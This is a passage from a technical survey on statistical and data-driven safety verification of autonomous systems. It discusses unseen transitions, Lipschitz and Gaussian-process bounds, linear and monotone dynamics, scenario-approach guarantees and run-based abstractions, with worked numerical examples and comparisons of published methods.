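On wlan-0, both versions visited every state. The grey-box version found the exact answer, but the black-box version's result was almost uninformative because it had no way to establish that nothing remained unseen. Conditions were also favourable for the black-box version, because the benchmarks are written models, with no cameras or neural networks, and p_min can be read off them.

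Later work handles more properties and needs fewer samples. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) covers long-run averages and systems in continuous time, and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) covers all of LTL. Both are among the six methods that Kueffner and colleagues fault for reusing the full error allowance at every check.

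The paper by Ashok and colleagues divides the error allowance correctly, but a bug made their program divide it incorrectly. Kueffner and colleagues fixed the bug, added the improvements of Meggendorfer and colleagues, and used the result as the older sound method in their comparison. They also proved that, if all rounds are equally long, halving the allowance in each round prevents the intervals from shrinking to zero. Ashok and colleagues had used 10,000 runs in every round. The newer methods can take p_min instead of a list of possible transitions, but they then use part of the error allowance to work out the list.

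### Three ways to treat a count of zero

An engineer who builds a perception model from data has to decide how to treat outcomes that never occurred. The easiest choice is to leave them out. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* computes its intervals in a loop over the estimates that occurred at least once in a given state. Read literally, the pseudocode gives no interval to an estimate that never occurred in that state, so the model cannot produce it there. The paper's safety theorem does not protect against this omission, because it assumes that the abstraction is sound.

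One of the paper's test cases is a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The model has 1,008 states with 100 samples each, and it sorts the errors in the estimated position into 11 levels. An error level with a true probability of 1% will be absent from 37% of such samples. With the paper's formula and an error allowance of 0.05, the interval for an unseen level would run from 0 to 5.9%. Adding these intervals would cost no extra confidence, since the formula already divides the allowance among all 11 levels, seen or not. (It does not divide it among the 1,008 states, so the stated confidence applies to each state separately and not to the whole table.)

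Giving the unseen outcome an interval from zero to its upper limit keeps the model sound, as long as someone can list the possible outputs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how such intervals affect verification. The paper calls an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. In a stable model, the adversary can change the probabilities but not the set of possible transitions. If an interval starts at zero, the adversary can remove that transition by setting its probability to zero.

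This matters for properties that require something to happen eventually. Suppose a car waits at a junction until its network reports that the road is clear. If the probability of that report is at least 0.001 at every step, the car will eventually drive on with probability 1. If the lower limit is zero, the adversary can withhold the report forever, and the guaranteed probability of driving on is 0. Bahmani and colleagues show that checking general LTL properties on models with zero lower limits amounts to solving a game against the adversary, while stable models allow faster methods designed for ordinary MDPs. The calculation for the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps is the same in both cases.

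Stability is only as trustworthy as the reason for excluding the other transitions. Bahmani and colleagues describe a method for linear systems with known equations and unknown noise. The exclusions are well founded there because the equations determine which transitions exist. They also write that models from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings by trial and error, are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability. Such a model's set of possible transitions is based only on the data, so it lacks any transition that the agent happened not to see.

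When nobody can list the possible outcomes, the engineer can add an extra successor that stands for everything else and treat it as a crash. Step 3 of the black-box algorithm assigns the leftover probability to this successor. The bound is pessimistic because the leftover also includes the statistical margin on outcomes that did occur. If a list is available, the engineer can assign the leftover to the worst outcome on it, which is often much less severe than a crash.

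### How much testing very small failure rates require

If the guarantee covers a limited time and every outcome with a count of zero gets a probability interval, unseen outcomes no longer make the guarantee unsound, but its strength depends on the amount of testing. Civil aviation commonly aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

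Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should give a system that has worked for t hours only about an even chance of working for another t hours.

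An abstraction can bound small probabilities with far less data than direct testing, because it multiplies larger probabilities together. The braking car reaches the 10 m bin only if the network misses the obstacle in three bins in a row. If each miss rate is at most 1%, this happens in at most one approach in a million. To establish all three limits with 95% confidence overall, the engineer needs 408 frames from each bin, or 1,224 in total, with no misses. Establishing the same bound by testing complete approaches would take about three million of them.

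The saving comes entirely from multiplying the three rates, which is valid only if a miss at one distance doesn't raise the chance of a miss at the next. Butler and Finelli objected to the same multiplication for systems that run several separately written versions of a program as backups for one another. They argued that when failures are this rare, no feasible experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently.

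## Smoothness and structure: what must be known to reason beyond the samples

A car can be in infinitely many states and tests cover only finitely many of them, so an engineer who wants to conclude anything about an untested state has to know how it relates to the tested ones. Samari and colleagues sort guarantees for systems without a known model into three types: those that are statistical, those that use a smoothness limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring states, and those that use a known structure such as linearity. Statistical guarantees can do without the smoothness limit if they leave out a small share of the states. The other two types can cover every state, but they need a fact about the system that the samples don't contain.

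### Extending a condition with a Lipschitz constant

Some safety proofs do without bins. A barrier certificate is a function b that assigns a number to every state. It is at most 0 in all starting states and above 0 in all unsafe ones, and it never rises from one step to the next. A run that starts at or below 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state. If f stands for the dynamics, the last requirement is

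g(x) = b(f(x)) − b(x) ≤ 0 for every state x.

The engineer chooses b, but if she doesn't know f, she can evaluate g only at states where she has observed what happens next.

A Lipschitz constant of g is a number L such that g never differs between two states by more than L times their distance. The covering radius r of a set of samples is the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample. If xᵢ is the sample nearest to x, then

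g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L · r.

So if the worst sampled value plus L · r is at most 0, the condition holds at every state. If the measurements are noise-free, this conclusion involves no probability.

Suppose the worst sampled value is −0.2 and L is 4. The covering radius must be at most 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. Let the state space be a cube with sides of length 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The engineer can cut the cube into cells with sides of 0.1 and sample the centre of each, which takes 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six. If L is defined using straight-line distance instead, the corners of a cell are further from its centre, so a grid needs 225 samples in two dimensions and about 244 million in six. Halving the margin from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of samples in six dimensions by about 64.

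Anyone can recompute the covering radius and the worst value from the data, but not L. If L_b and L_f are Lipschitz constants of b and f, then L_b · (L_f + 1) is a Lipschitz constant of g. In this example, the engineer knows L_b because she chose b, but she doesn't know L_f, which bounds how much the dynamics can magnify a small difference in the starting state. With L_b = 1 and L_f = 3, the formula gives the 4 used above.

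### Where the constant comes from

The obvious estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two samples. No slope exceeds L by definition, so if the samples are noiseless, this estimate is either exact or too small. An estimate that is too small leads the engineer to certify states that she shouldn't.

One pair of samples with a steeper slope is enough to refute a proposed L, but no amount of data can confirm it. If all 100 samples in the two-dimensional example have the value −0.2, the slope between every pair is 0, and an engineer who estimates L as 0 will conclude that the condition holds everywhere. But a function with spikes of slope 10 between the samples produces the same data and reaches +0.3. More samples only force the spikes to be narrower or steeper.

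Noise adds the opposite error by making the estimated slope too large. If two measurements of the same state differ because of noise, the slope between them is infinite.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, treat the slopes between samples as random draws from a distribution whose upper end is the true Lipschitz constant L. They fit a smooth curve to the observed slopes and estimate L as the point where the curve drops below a small threshold. They avoid the older remedy of inflating the steepest observed slope because that is provably unreliable. Their method assumes that the samples surround a region where the function is steepest. For the function 1.5 · sin(q), samples on both sides of zero are enough. For an unknown function, someone has to know in advance where such a region is, because it can't be determined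 from the data.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. They train a neural network to predict a robot's next state and want to know how wrong it can be away from the training data. Their bound on the prediction error is L · r + e, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, r is the covering radius of the training data and e is the largest error on those data. In their one-dimensional illustration, this is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186. They estimate L as follows:

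1. Draw a batch of random pairs of states and record the steepest slope in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Compare the fitted distribution with the recorded maxima in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and give up if the test rejects the fit at the 5% level.
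5. Add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit.

The justification is a theorem about the maxima of increasingly large batches. If the distribution of these maxima converges after suitable rescaling, the limit is one of three types, and only the reverse Weibull type has a finite upper endpoint. The method therefore assumes that the limit is of this type and that the batches are large enough for it to apply. Knuth and colleagues say that the stated probability is valid only as the batch size tends to infinity.

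The test in step 4 can detect a bad fit, but it doesn't protect against a small steep region. If such a region fills one millionth of the state space, there is a 98% chance that none of 10,000 random pairs has a point in it. The recorded maxima then describe only the rest of the function, and they may fit the distribution perfectly. This is the same problem as the unseen transition, except that the samples miss a steep slope instead of a crash.

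Knuth and colleagues need three such constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability ρ, they calculate that all three are high enough with probability ρ³. This assumes the estimates fail independently, but dropping the assumption changes the result only slightly. For ρ = 0.95, the product is 0.857, while the union bound guarantees at least 0.85 without independence.

Guarantees for a finite number of samples also exist. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, note that methods for estimating L from observations alone need additional smoothness assumptions. A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the slope of the function itself changes at a rate of at most M, and neighbouring samples are a distance h apart. Somewhere between two neighbours the function has exactly the slope of the line that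 joins them, and nowhere between them can its slope differ from that by more than M · h. So

L ≤ (steepest slope between neighbours) + M · h.

With M = 20 and h = 0.01, the correction is 0.2. This gives a proof from finitely many noiseless samples, but the engineer now has to know M instead of L, and the number of samples on a grid with spacing h still grows as (1/h)ⁿ in n dimensions.

Physics is a better source. A car that brakes from one metre further away, at the same speed and on the same road, stops one metre further away, so mechanics supplies this part of L_f without any data. For a neural network with known weights, software can compute an upper bound on L, although Knuth and colleagues found that the tightest method did not scale to their networks. Neither mechanics nor this software covers the step from the car's position to the camera image. If a parked van comes into view from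 behind a hedge, the image changes abruptly, and no law of mechanics limits how fast a network's miss rate can change with distance.

### Gaussian-process models and their norm bound

Gaussian-process regression is another popular way to reason between samples. It fits a curve to noisy measurements of an unknown function f and returns two numbers for every x: a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the samples and grows away from them. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which expresses how closely the values at two points are related. Under suitable assumptions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all x at once:

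|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x), where β = B + (a term computed from the data, the noise level and δ).

B is an upper bound on the norm of f, and the data do not provide it. The norm roughly measures how large and how wiggly f is, relative to the kernel. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

*Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) uses such error bands to build an interval MDP of a system with unknown dynamics. To obtain B, it states that the norm of f is at most the largest absolute value of f divided by the square root of the kernel's smallest value. With this formula, a limit on the size of f would be enough to obtain B, but the formula fails for the bell-shaped kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) on the interval from 0 to 1 and the function f(x)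 = k(x, 0) − k(x, 1). The largest absolute value of f is 0.393 and the smallest value of the kernel is 0.607, so the formula gives a bound of 0.393 / √0.607 = 0.505. By the definition, the squared norm is 1 − 2 × 0.607 + 1 = 0.787, so the norm is 0.887. An abstraction that relies on this formula can therefore have error bands that are too narrow.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. They study SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying settings on it. Each setting must keep performance above a safety threshold, and SafeOpt uses the error band to decide which settings it may try. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, usually a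 constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with fresh noise each time. Where the algorithm used the proven formula, they set δ to 0.01, so at most 1% of runs on any function should have included an unsafe trial.

| How the algorithm judged safety | Unsafe runs, average over all functions | Unsafe runs out of 10,000, worst function | Runs that never got started |
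|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β = 2 | 3.95% | 2,862 | 1.93% |
| Proven β, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.859% | 1,338 | 3.16% |
| Proven β, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0 | 30.40% |
| Proven β, norm set too high (20) | 0% | 0 | 68.34% |
| Known L and noise bound | 0% | 0 | 0.018% |

An engineer has one machine and doesn't know which of the 100 functions it resembles, so a harmless-looking average doesn't rule out a worst case for that machine. Choosing a very large B for safety makes the band so wide that the algorithm often has nothing it may try. Unsafe runs also occurred when the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the function is expected to vary, was four times too long.

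The last row is their own algorithm, LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising settings, but it judges their safety by a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at setting x, it considers another setting x′ safe if y − E − L · d(x, x′) is at least the threshold, where d is the distance. The proof takes one line:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′).

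If L and E are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. The zero in the table therefore confirms the proof but is no evidence that an engineer could find L in practice. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that an engineer can't estimate L by experiment here, because the experiments would themselves have to be safe.

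Their follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), uses the same experiments and describes the norm as "impossible to reliably bound" from established engineering knowledge at present. For L, it suggests physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation. A value of L from a simulation holds for the real machine only if the simulated function is at least as steep as the real one.

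Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that L and the noise bound are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They prefer to estimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far and sorts them by norm. It may discard some of the largest norms, just under 80 with their settings, and takes the largest remaining one as B. A separate neural network can raise this value but not lower it. They prove that, with 99% confidence, B is high enough with probability at least 90%. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too low for two. They also tuned a real pendulum's controller in 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

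The proof assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the 1,000 generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about f, since f is one fixed function and nobody can sample from the distribution it came from. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so testing on them could hardly show what happens when the true function is generated differently. Neither data nor physics can establish whether the assumption holds for a given machine. L at least has a physical meaning that an engineer can argue about, which is a good reason to prefer it where mechanics limits the rates of change.

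### Linear dynamics

A system with n state variables and m inputs is linear if its next state is x⁺ = A x + B u for two fixed matrices A and B (this B has nothing to do with the norm bound). Suppose the engineer doesn't know the matrices but has recorded T steps without noise. She writes the observed states as the columns of a matrix X₀, the inputs as the columns of U₀ and the next states as the columns of X₁. Every recorded step obeys the same equation, so

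X₁ = A X₀ + B U₀.

Now take a state x and an input u that she has never tried. If she can find weights α with X₀ α = x and U₀ α = u, then

A x + B u = A X₀ α + B U₀ α = X₁ α.

The next state is the same weighted sum of the next states she has already seen, so she can predict it without computing A or B. Such weights exist for every x and u exactly when the matrix formed by stacking X₀ on top of U₀ has rank n + m. This is what "sufficiently rich" means, and she can check it from her data. It takes at least n + m samples, so eight can be enough for a system with six state variables and two inputs.

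Suppose a linear system with one state variable and one input moved from x = 1 to 0.9 with u = 0, and from x = 1 to 1.4 with u = 1. An engineer can use these two samples to calculate the next state from x = 10 with u = −4, although x = 10 is far outside the data. The samples get weights 14 and −4, because 14 × 1 − 4 × 1 = 10 for the state and 14 × 0 − 4 × 1 = −4 for the input. The next state is therefore 14 × 0.9 − 4 × 1.4 = 7. If the engineer had always set the input to half the state, the data would have rank 1, and no amount of such data would separate the effect of the input from that of the state.

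The same calculation covers a system with a feedback controller u = K x. The engineer solves X₀ G = I and U₀ G = K for a matrix G, where I is the identity matrix. The closed loop is then x⁺ = X₁ G x, which she can analyse with any method for known linear systems.

She cannot establish linearity from the samples. A third sample off the line would refute it, but samples on the line would also fit a function that spikes between them. Physics can justify linearity within a known range, usually as an approximation with a known error. For example, the force on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, and replacing the sine with the angle causes an error of at most 0.0014 for angles up to 0.2 radians.

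### Noise with a known bound

An error of this kind is easy to include in the linear calculation. Suppose each recorded next state contains an unknown disturbance of size at most E. The prediction X₁ α then contains the weighted sum of these disturbances, so it is wrong by at most

E · (|α₁| + |α₂| + … ).

With E = 0.1, the prediction of 7 in the example is off by at most 0.1 × (14 + 4) = 1.8, and the disturbance in the new step can add at most another 0.1. Better placed samples reduce the prediction error. If the engineer had tested x = 10 with inputs of 0 and −10, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the prediction would be off by at most 0.1.

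Whether a bound E exists depends on the source of the noise. A sensor that rounds to the nearest centimetre has an error of at most half a centimetre, and play in a gearbox has a mechanical limit. Noise with a bell-shaped distribution, which many simulations use, has no limit. Data can show that a proposed E is too small, for instance when no pair of matrices A and B fits all the samples within it, but not that E is large enough, since the next disturbance may exceed all earlier ones.

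### Monotone systems

Monotonicity means that more of every input never produces less of the output. If each coordinate of x lies between the corresponding coordinates of two samples p and q, then

f(p) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(q).

Two samples at opposite corners thus bound f on the whole box between them, in any number of dimensions and without L. The width of the bound is the difference between f(p) and f(q), so a precise answer may still need many boxes. For example, stopping distance increases with speed, so tests at 10 and 12 metres per second on the same road with the same brakes bound the stopping distance at 11.

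This would also solve a problem in the braking-car example. If the network's miss rate never fell as distance grew, tests at the far edge of each bin would give an upper bound on the miss rate for the whole bin. The 0.029 calculated earlier from far-edge rates would then be a valid upper bound on the probability of reaching the 10 m bin, ignoring sampling error and dependence between misses.

Mechanics gives a reason to believe that stopping distance is monotonic, but there is no such reason for a network's detections. A network may detect a van at 15 metres and miss it at 8, where the van no longer fits in the image. Tests at several distances could reveal such a reversal, but they could not rule one out between them.

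### Abstractions of unknown dynamics

Recent methods build an interval MDP without the system's equations by combining a Lipschitz constant with the counting described in earlier sections. Nazeri and colleagues use only recorded triples of state, input and next state, plus upper bounds on how strongly the next state can depend on the current state and the input. They don't need to know the noise or its distribution, but they assume that the noise is independent at each step and always follows the same distribution. Some earlier methods needed separate samples of the noise-free dynamics, which a real machine cannot provide.

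The main idea is to ask where all the other states in the bin would have gone under the same noise. Suppose bins are 1 unit wide, L is 0.5 and a sample starts in the middle of its bin. Every other state in the bin is at most 0.5 away, so with the same noise and input it would have landed within 0.25 of the observed next state. If that next state is 3.6, all of them would have landed between 3.35 and 3.85, inside the bin from 3 to 4. If it is 3.9, they would have landed between 3.65 and 4.15, so some may be in the next bin. For every state x in the starting bin, this gives

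P(range lies inside the target bin) ≤ P(x moves to the target bin) ≤ P(range touches the target bin).

The method counts how often each of the two outer events occurs and computes Clopper-Pearson limits from the counts. The resulting intervals cover both sampling error and variation within the bin, though their coverage of the variation within the bin depends on L being correct.

Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the number of intervals by counting along each coordinate separately. With κ bins per coordinate and n coordinates, the number falls by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n, which is 6,750 for 30 bins in four dimensions. They can multiply the separate results only if the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others, given the current state and input.

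They compared this with the 2025 method on five simulated systems, at 95% confidence. These are the guaranteed probabilities of reaching a goal for three of them, with 1,000 and 25,000 samples for each combination of bin and action:

| System | Dimensions | 2025 method, 1,000 / 25,000 samples | 2026 method, 1,000 / 25,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 35.0% / 89.3% | 49.4% / 90.8% |
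| Unicycle with an obstacle | 3 | 0.09% / 86.1% | 26.8% / 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 4 | out of memory | 50.2% / 86.8% |

For the planar robot, the 2026 method needed 3.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the older one, and a laptop built the largest abstraction in about 2.3 hours. However, the 86.8% result used 182 billion transitions, with 25,000 samples for each of nine actions in each of 810,000 bins. A simulator can produce that many, but a real robot taking one step per second would need about 5,800 years.

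The method gives every transition's probability an upper bound above zero, so some properties get a trivial answer when the run has no time limit, as with the warehouse robots.

Independence between coordinates is the easiest assumption to test. The engineer can repeat the same action from the same state and see whether the coordinates of the next state vary together. This test can reveal dependence but cannot prove independence. Physical knowledge can support the assumption when the disturbances have separate sources, such as two motors. A gust of wind that pushes a robot diagonally would violate it. The bounds on L have to come from physics. In these experiments they are easy to calculate because the five systems have written equations.

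The method requires that, under the same noise, nearby states lead to nearby next states. The braking car doesn't meet this requirement, because its detector has only two outputs. In the same light and weather, the network may detect the obstacle at 22.0 metres and miss it at 22.1. The car moves 5 metres and stops if it detects the obstacle, but moves 10 metres if it misses. However close the two starting points are, the next positions can differ by about 5 metres, so no finite L exists for the closed loop. The engineer can still use the method for the brakes and tyres, with the braking command as a known input, but she needs a separate model for perception. In that model, the miss rate averaged over light and weather might vary smoothly, but a limit on how fast it varies would also have to come from outside the samples.

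## Guarantees that hold for most states but not all

Without a Lipschitz constant, an engineer can still prove something about untested states. If she draws her test states at random and a condition holds in all of them, it probably fails in only a small share of the others. This requires far fewer assumptions than methods based on smoothness. But a proof by abstraction needs the condition to hold in every state, and even a small failure rate falls well short of that.

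### The scenario approach

Take the barrier certificate again, the function b whose value must never rise from one step to the next. Suppose the engineer builds b as a weighted sum of known functions and has ten numbers to choose, say nine weights and a safety margin. She needs b(f(x)) − b(x) ≤ 0 in infinitely many states x, and she doesn't know the dynamics f. The scenario approach replaces the infinite list of conditions with a finite one:

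1. Draw N states independently from some distribution, often the uniform one.
2. Run the system for one step from each of them and record the next state.
3. Choose the ten numbers so that the condition holds at all N samples with the largest possible margin.
4. Bound the violation rate, which is the probability that the condition fails in a new state from the same distribution.

Campi and Garatti proved the bound for step 4 in 2008. Let d be the count of numbers to choose, ε the violation rate the engineer will tolerate, and β the probability of drawing a sample so unlucky that the true rate is higher than ε. It is enough that

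Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1.

The theorem works for any sampling distribution, known or unknown. It does require a convex problem, which the engineer has here because the condition is linear in the weights. A simpler formula asks for slightly more samples than necessary:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

*PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this version to fit a simple model to observed trajectories and to bound how far new ones stray from it. With ten numbers to choose, a violation rate of 0.01 and β at one in a million, the simple formula gives 200 × (13.82 + 10), so 4,764 samples are enough. The exact sum reduces this to about 3,260. Lowering β to one in ten billion raises the simple formula's figure only to 6,606, but lowering the violation rate to 0.001 multiplies the number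 of samples by ten.

If the engineer had fixed her certificate before drawing any data, 1,375 passes without a failure would have been enough. She needs the remaining samples because she fits the certificate to the data. The number needed is finite because, in a convex problem, at most d of the samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others changes nothing. Suppose ten particular samples determine a certificate with a violation rate above 1%. The probability that the other N − 10 samples all satisfy it is below 0.99ᴺ⁻¹⁰. Summing this bound over every choice of ten samples from N gives a total that drops below one in a million at about 9,000 samples. The 2008 theorem uses a tighter bound and needs little more than a third as many.

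As Samari and colleagues point out, the result has the same form as a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. "Probably" refers to the confidence level and "approximately correct" to the violation rate.

### Where the exceptions lie

A conservative abstraction must include every transition the system can make. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list missing transitions among the four typical errors of inexperienced model builders. A violation rate of 1% allows this error in 1% of the states, which could be anywhere. If they all lie in a doorway that takes up 1% of the floor, and every route a robot can take passes through that doorway, then every run enters a state with a missing transition.

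*Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) gives a small example in which every run reaches the few states that a model gets wrong. The state x is a number between 0 and 1. If x is above 0.01, the system moves to x/2. Otherwise it jumps to x/2 + 1/2. When states are sampled uniformly, 1% of the samples show a jump, so a model without the jump has a violation rate of 1%. But every run halves x until it is 0.01 or below, then jumps, and jumps again every seventh step after that. In the long run, jumps make up about 14% of its steps.

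The problem is that the dynamics and the controller determine which states a closed-loop system visits, regardless of the sampling distribution.

Even with the right distribution at every step, the chance of meeting an exception grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an exception, the union bound over 100 steps is 100%, which gives no guarantee. If the steps are independent, 63% of 100-step runs meet at least one exception. Keeping the total to 1% requires a rate of 0.01% per step, which takes about 476,000 samples under the simple formula.

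### A ship that has to dock

Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, used random samples to build the abstraction itself. Their test case is a simulated ship that must reach a docking area within two minutes and avoid two obstacles. They divided its two position coordinates and its heading into 15 intervals each, which gives 3,375 bins. Every five seconds the controller picks one of 64 combinations of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. For each bin and each command, they drew M random states from the bin, simulated five seconds from each, and listed every bin where a sample landed.

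The list should contain the ship's next bin with probability at least 1 − μ when the ship starts from a new random state in the old one. With n bins, m commands and a total error allowance of δ, this takes

M ≥ (1/μ) · (n · ln 2 + ln(n · m / δ)).

The term n · ln 2 comes from the 2ⁿ possible lists for n bins. If a list misses the next bin with probability above μ, the chance that it agrees with all M samples is at most e^(−μM). The union bound then covers all lists, bins and commands.

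Devonport and colleagues set μ to 0.1 and δ to one in a million, which requires 23,655 samples for every pair of bin and command, or 5.1 billion simulated steps in total. Building the model took 18 hours and computing a controller took four minutes. The controller has a winning strategy in the model from more than 92% of the state space, and both simulated runs in the paper reach the dock without touching an obstacle.

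The guarantee is much weaker than those two runs suggest. By their theorem, a run of m steps meets the requirement with probability at least (1 − μ)ᵐ. For a two-minute run, which has 24 steps, μ = 0.1 guarantees a probability of only about 8%. Raising this to 95% would take a μ of about 0.002 and 1.1 million samples per pair. Knowledge of the ship would help more than computing time. Nearly all of the 23,655 samples are needed because the ship could land in any combination of the 3,375 bins. If physics limited it to 27 known bins, 449 samples would be enough. Devonport and colleagues suggest using such information in future work.

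More seriously, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo object in their successor paper, *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024), that the method chains one-step samples in a way that violates the assumptions of its own bound. The 90% applies to a state drawn at random from the bin, but after the first step the ship is wherever the previous step put it, which may always be the same corner. Their 2022 paper contains a sketch of such a bin. Every run enters one part of it and goes on from there to an unsafe region, while most samples from the whole bin go somewhere safe. If the dangerous part is small enough, the samples miss it and the model leaves out the unsafe successor. So the 8% isn't guaranteed either, unless the engineer can show that the ship arrives in each bin with the distribution she sampled from.

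### Sampling whole runs

To fix this, Coppola and colleagues proposed in 2022 treating an entire run as one sample. The engineer draws a random starting state, lets the system run for H steps and records what it does. The violation rate is now the share of runs that do something the model doesn't allow, so she doesn't need to chain steps together.

The system outputs a label at each step, such as A, B or C, and each state in their abstract model is a fixed-length sequence of these labels that occurred somewhere in the data. The next state drops the first label and adds a new one at the end, so ABC can lead to any of BCA, BCB and BCC that occur in the data. Using longer sequences rules out more runs that the real system can't produce, but there are then more sequences to observe.

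The violation bound depends on how repetitive the data are. Coppola and colleagues look for the smallest set of recorded runs that contains every observed sequence. If a few runs are enough, new runs will rarely contain a sequence that hasn't been observed.

They tried this on an agent that had learned by trial and error to cross a square area, avoid obstacles and reach a target. They recorded 10,000 runs of 40 steps and used a memory of 27 labels. The data contained only 27 different sequences, and three of the runs covered all of them. The probability that a new run contains an unseen sequence is at most 0.41%, and this bound has an error probability of 10⁻¹². Every run of the model reaches the target safely, so at least 99.59% of the agent's runs do too.

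For this one property, the abstraction doesn't improve on plain testing. All 10,000 runs succeeded, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.28% on the failure rate at the same confidence. But with the abstraction, one dataset and one confidence statement cover every property of the 40-step label sequences, including properties the engineer thinks of later.

The engineer's guarantee does not cover anything after step 40. Coppola and colleagues state that no useful bound for longer runs is possible without further assumptions. In the jumping system, for example, if the threshold were one in a billion instead of 0.01, most short runs would show no jump and every long run would contain one. To extend the guarantee, the engineer has to know how long a run must be to show all the behavior it will ever show. For the jumping system with a threshold of 0.01, runs of nine labels are long enough,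 and 10,000 of them gave a violation bound of 0.35% for unlimited time. But Coppola and colleagues worked out the nine-label length from the system's equations.

Their 2024 paper extends the method to controller design, where the guarantee is weaker. The commands in the data are random, but the finished controller chooses its own. A bad starting state might have only one bad sequence of commands, which random commands would rarely hit but the controller might choose every time. The violation bound is therefore multiplied by the number of possible command sequences.

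They tested this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to get out of a valley and up a hill. To keep the number of sequences small, they held each command for 50 time steps, so a run of 250 steps contained five decisions between two commands, or 32 possible sequences. With 99.9% confidence, a million runs gave a violation bound of 0.075% for random commands, which is multiplied by 32 to give 2.4% for a controller the engineer chooses. With twenty decisions, there would be over a million sequences, and multiplying by that number would make the bound useless.

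With the same budget, they also trained a controller by reinforcement learning and then verified it. A finished controller leaves no commands to choose, so the factor is 1. The bound was 1.4%, and the car reached the top an average of 39 steps sooner. Training first is better when the task is fixed, but the engineer has to repeat the verification for every new controller.

Extending a guarantee beyond the recorded horizon weakens it considerably here too. For a linear system with three commands, going from four steps to five raised the violation bound from 1.2% to 14%, and required assuming a limit on how strongly the dynamics can squeeze neighbouring states together. Recording new runs of five steps, and assuming that the system contracts towards a fixed point, gave a bound of 6.2% for runs of any length.

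*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, a 2025 paper on battery control, builds its model from sampled runs in the same way and describes it as conservative "up to a probability". This is accurate because a property proved for the model carries over to most runs of the battery.

An engineer who already has approximate equations can start from them. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) add ranges for disturbances and measurement noise to a given model and make them just large enough for the model to reproduce every recorded run. This kind of agreement between a model and observed behaviour is called conformance. Only a few numbers describe the ranges, so the scenario theorem needs few runs. For a simulated pendulum with five such numbers, 500 runs are enough to cover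 at least 95% of new runs with an error probability below one in a million. Covering 98% takes about 1,160.

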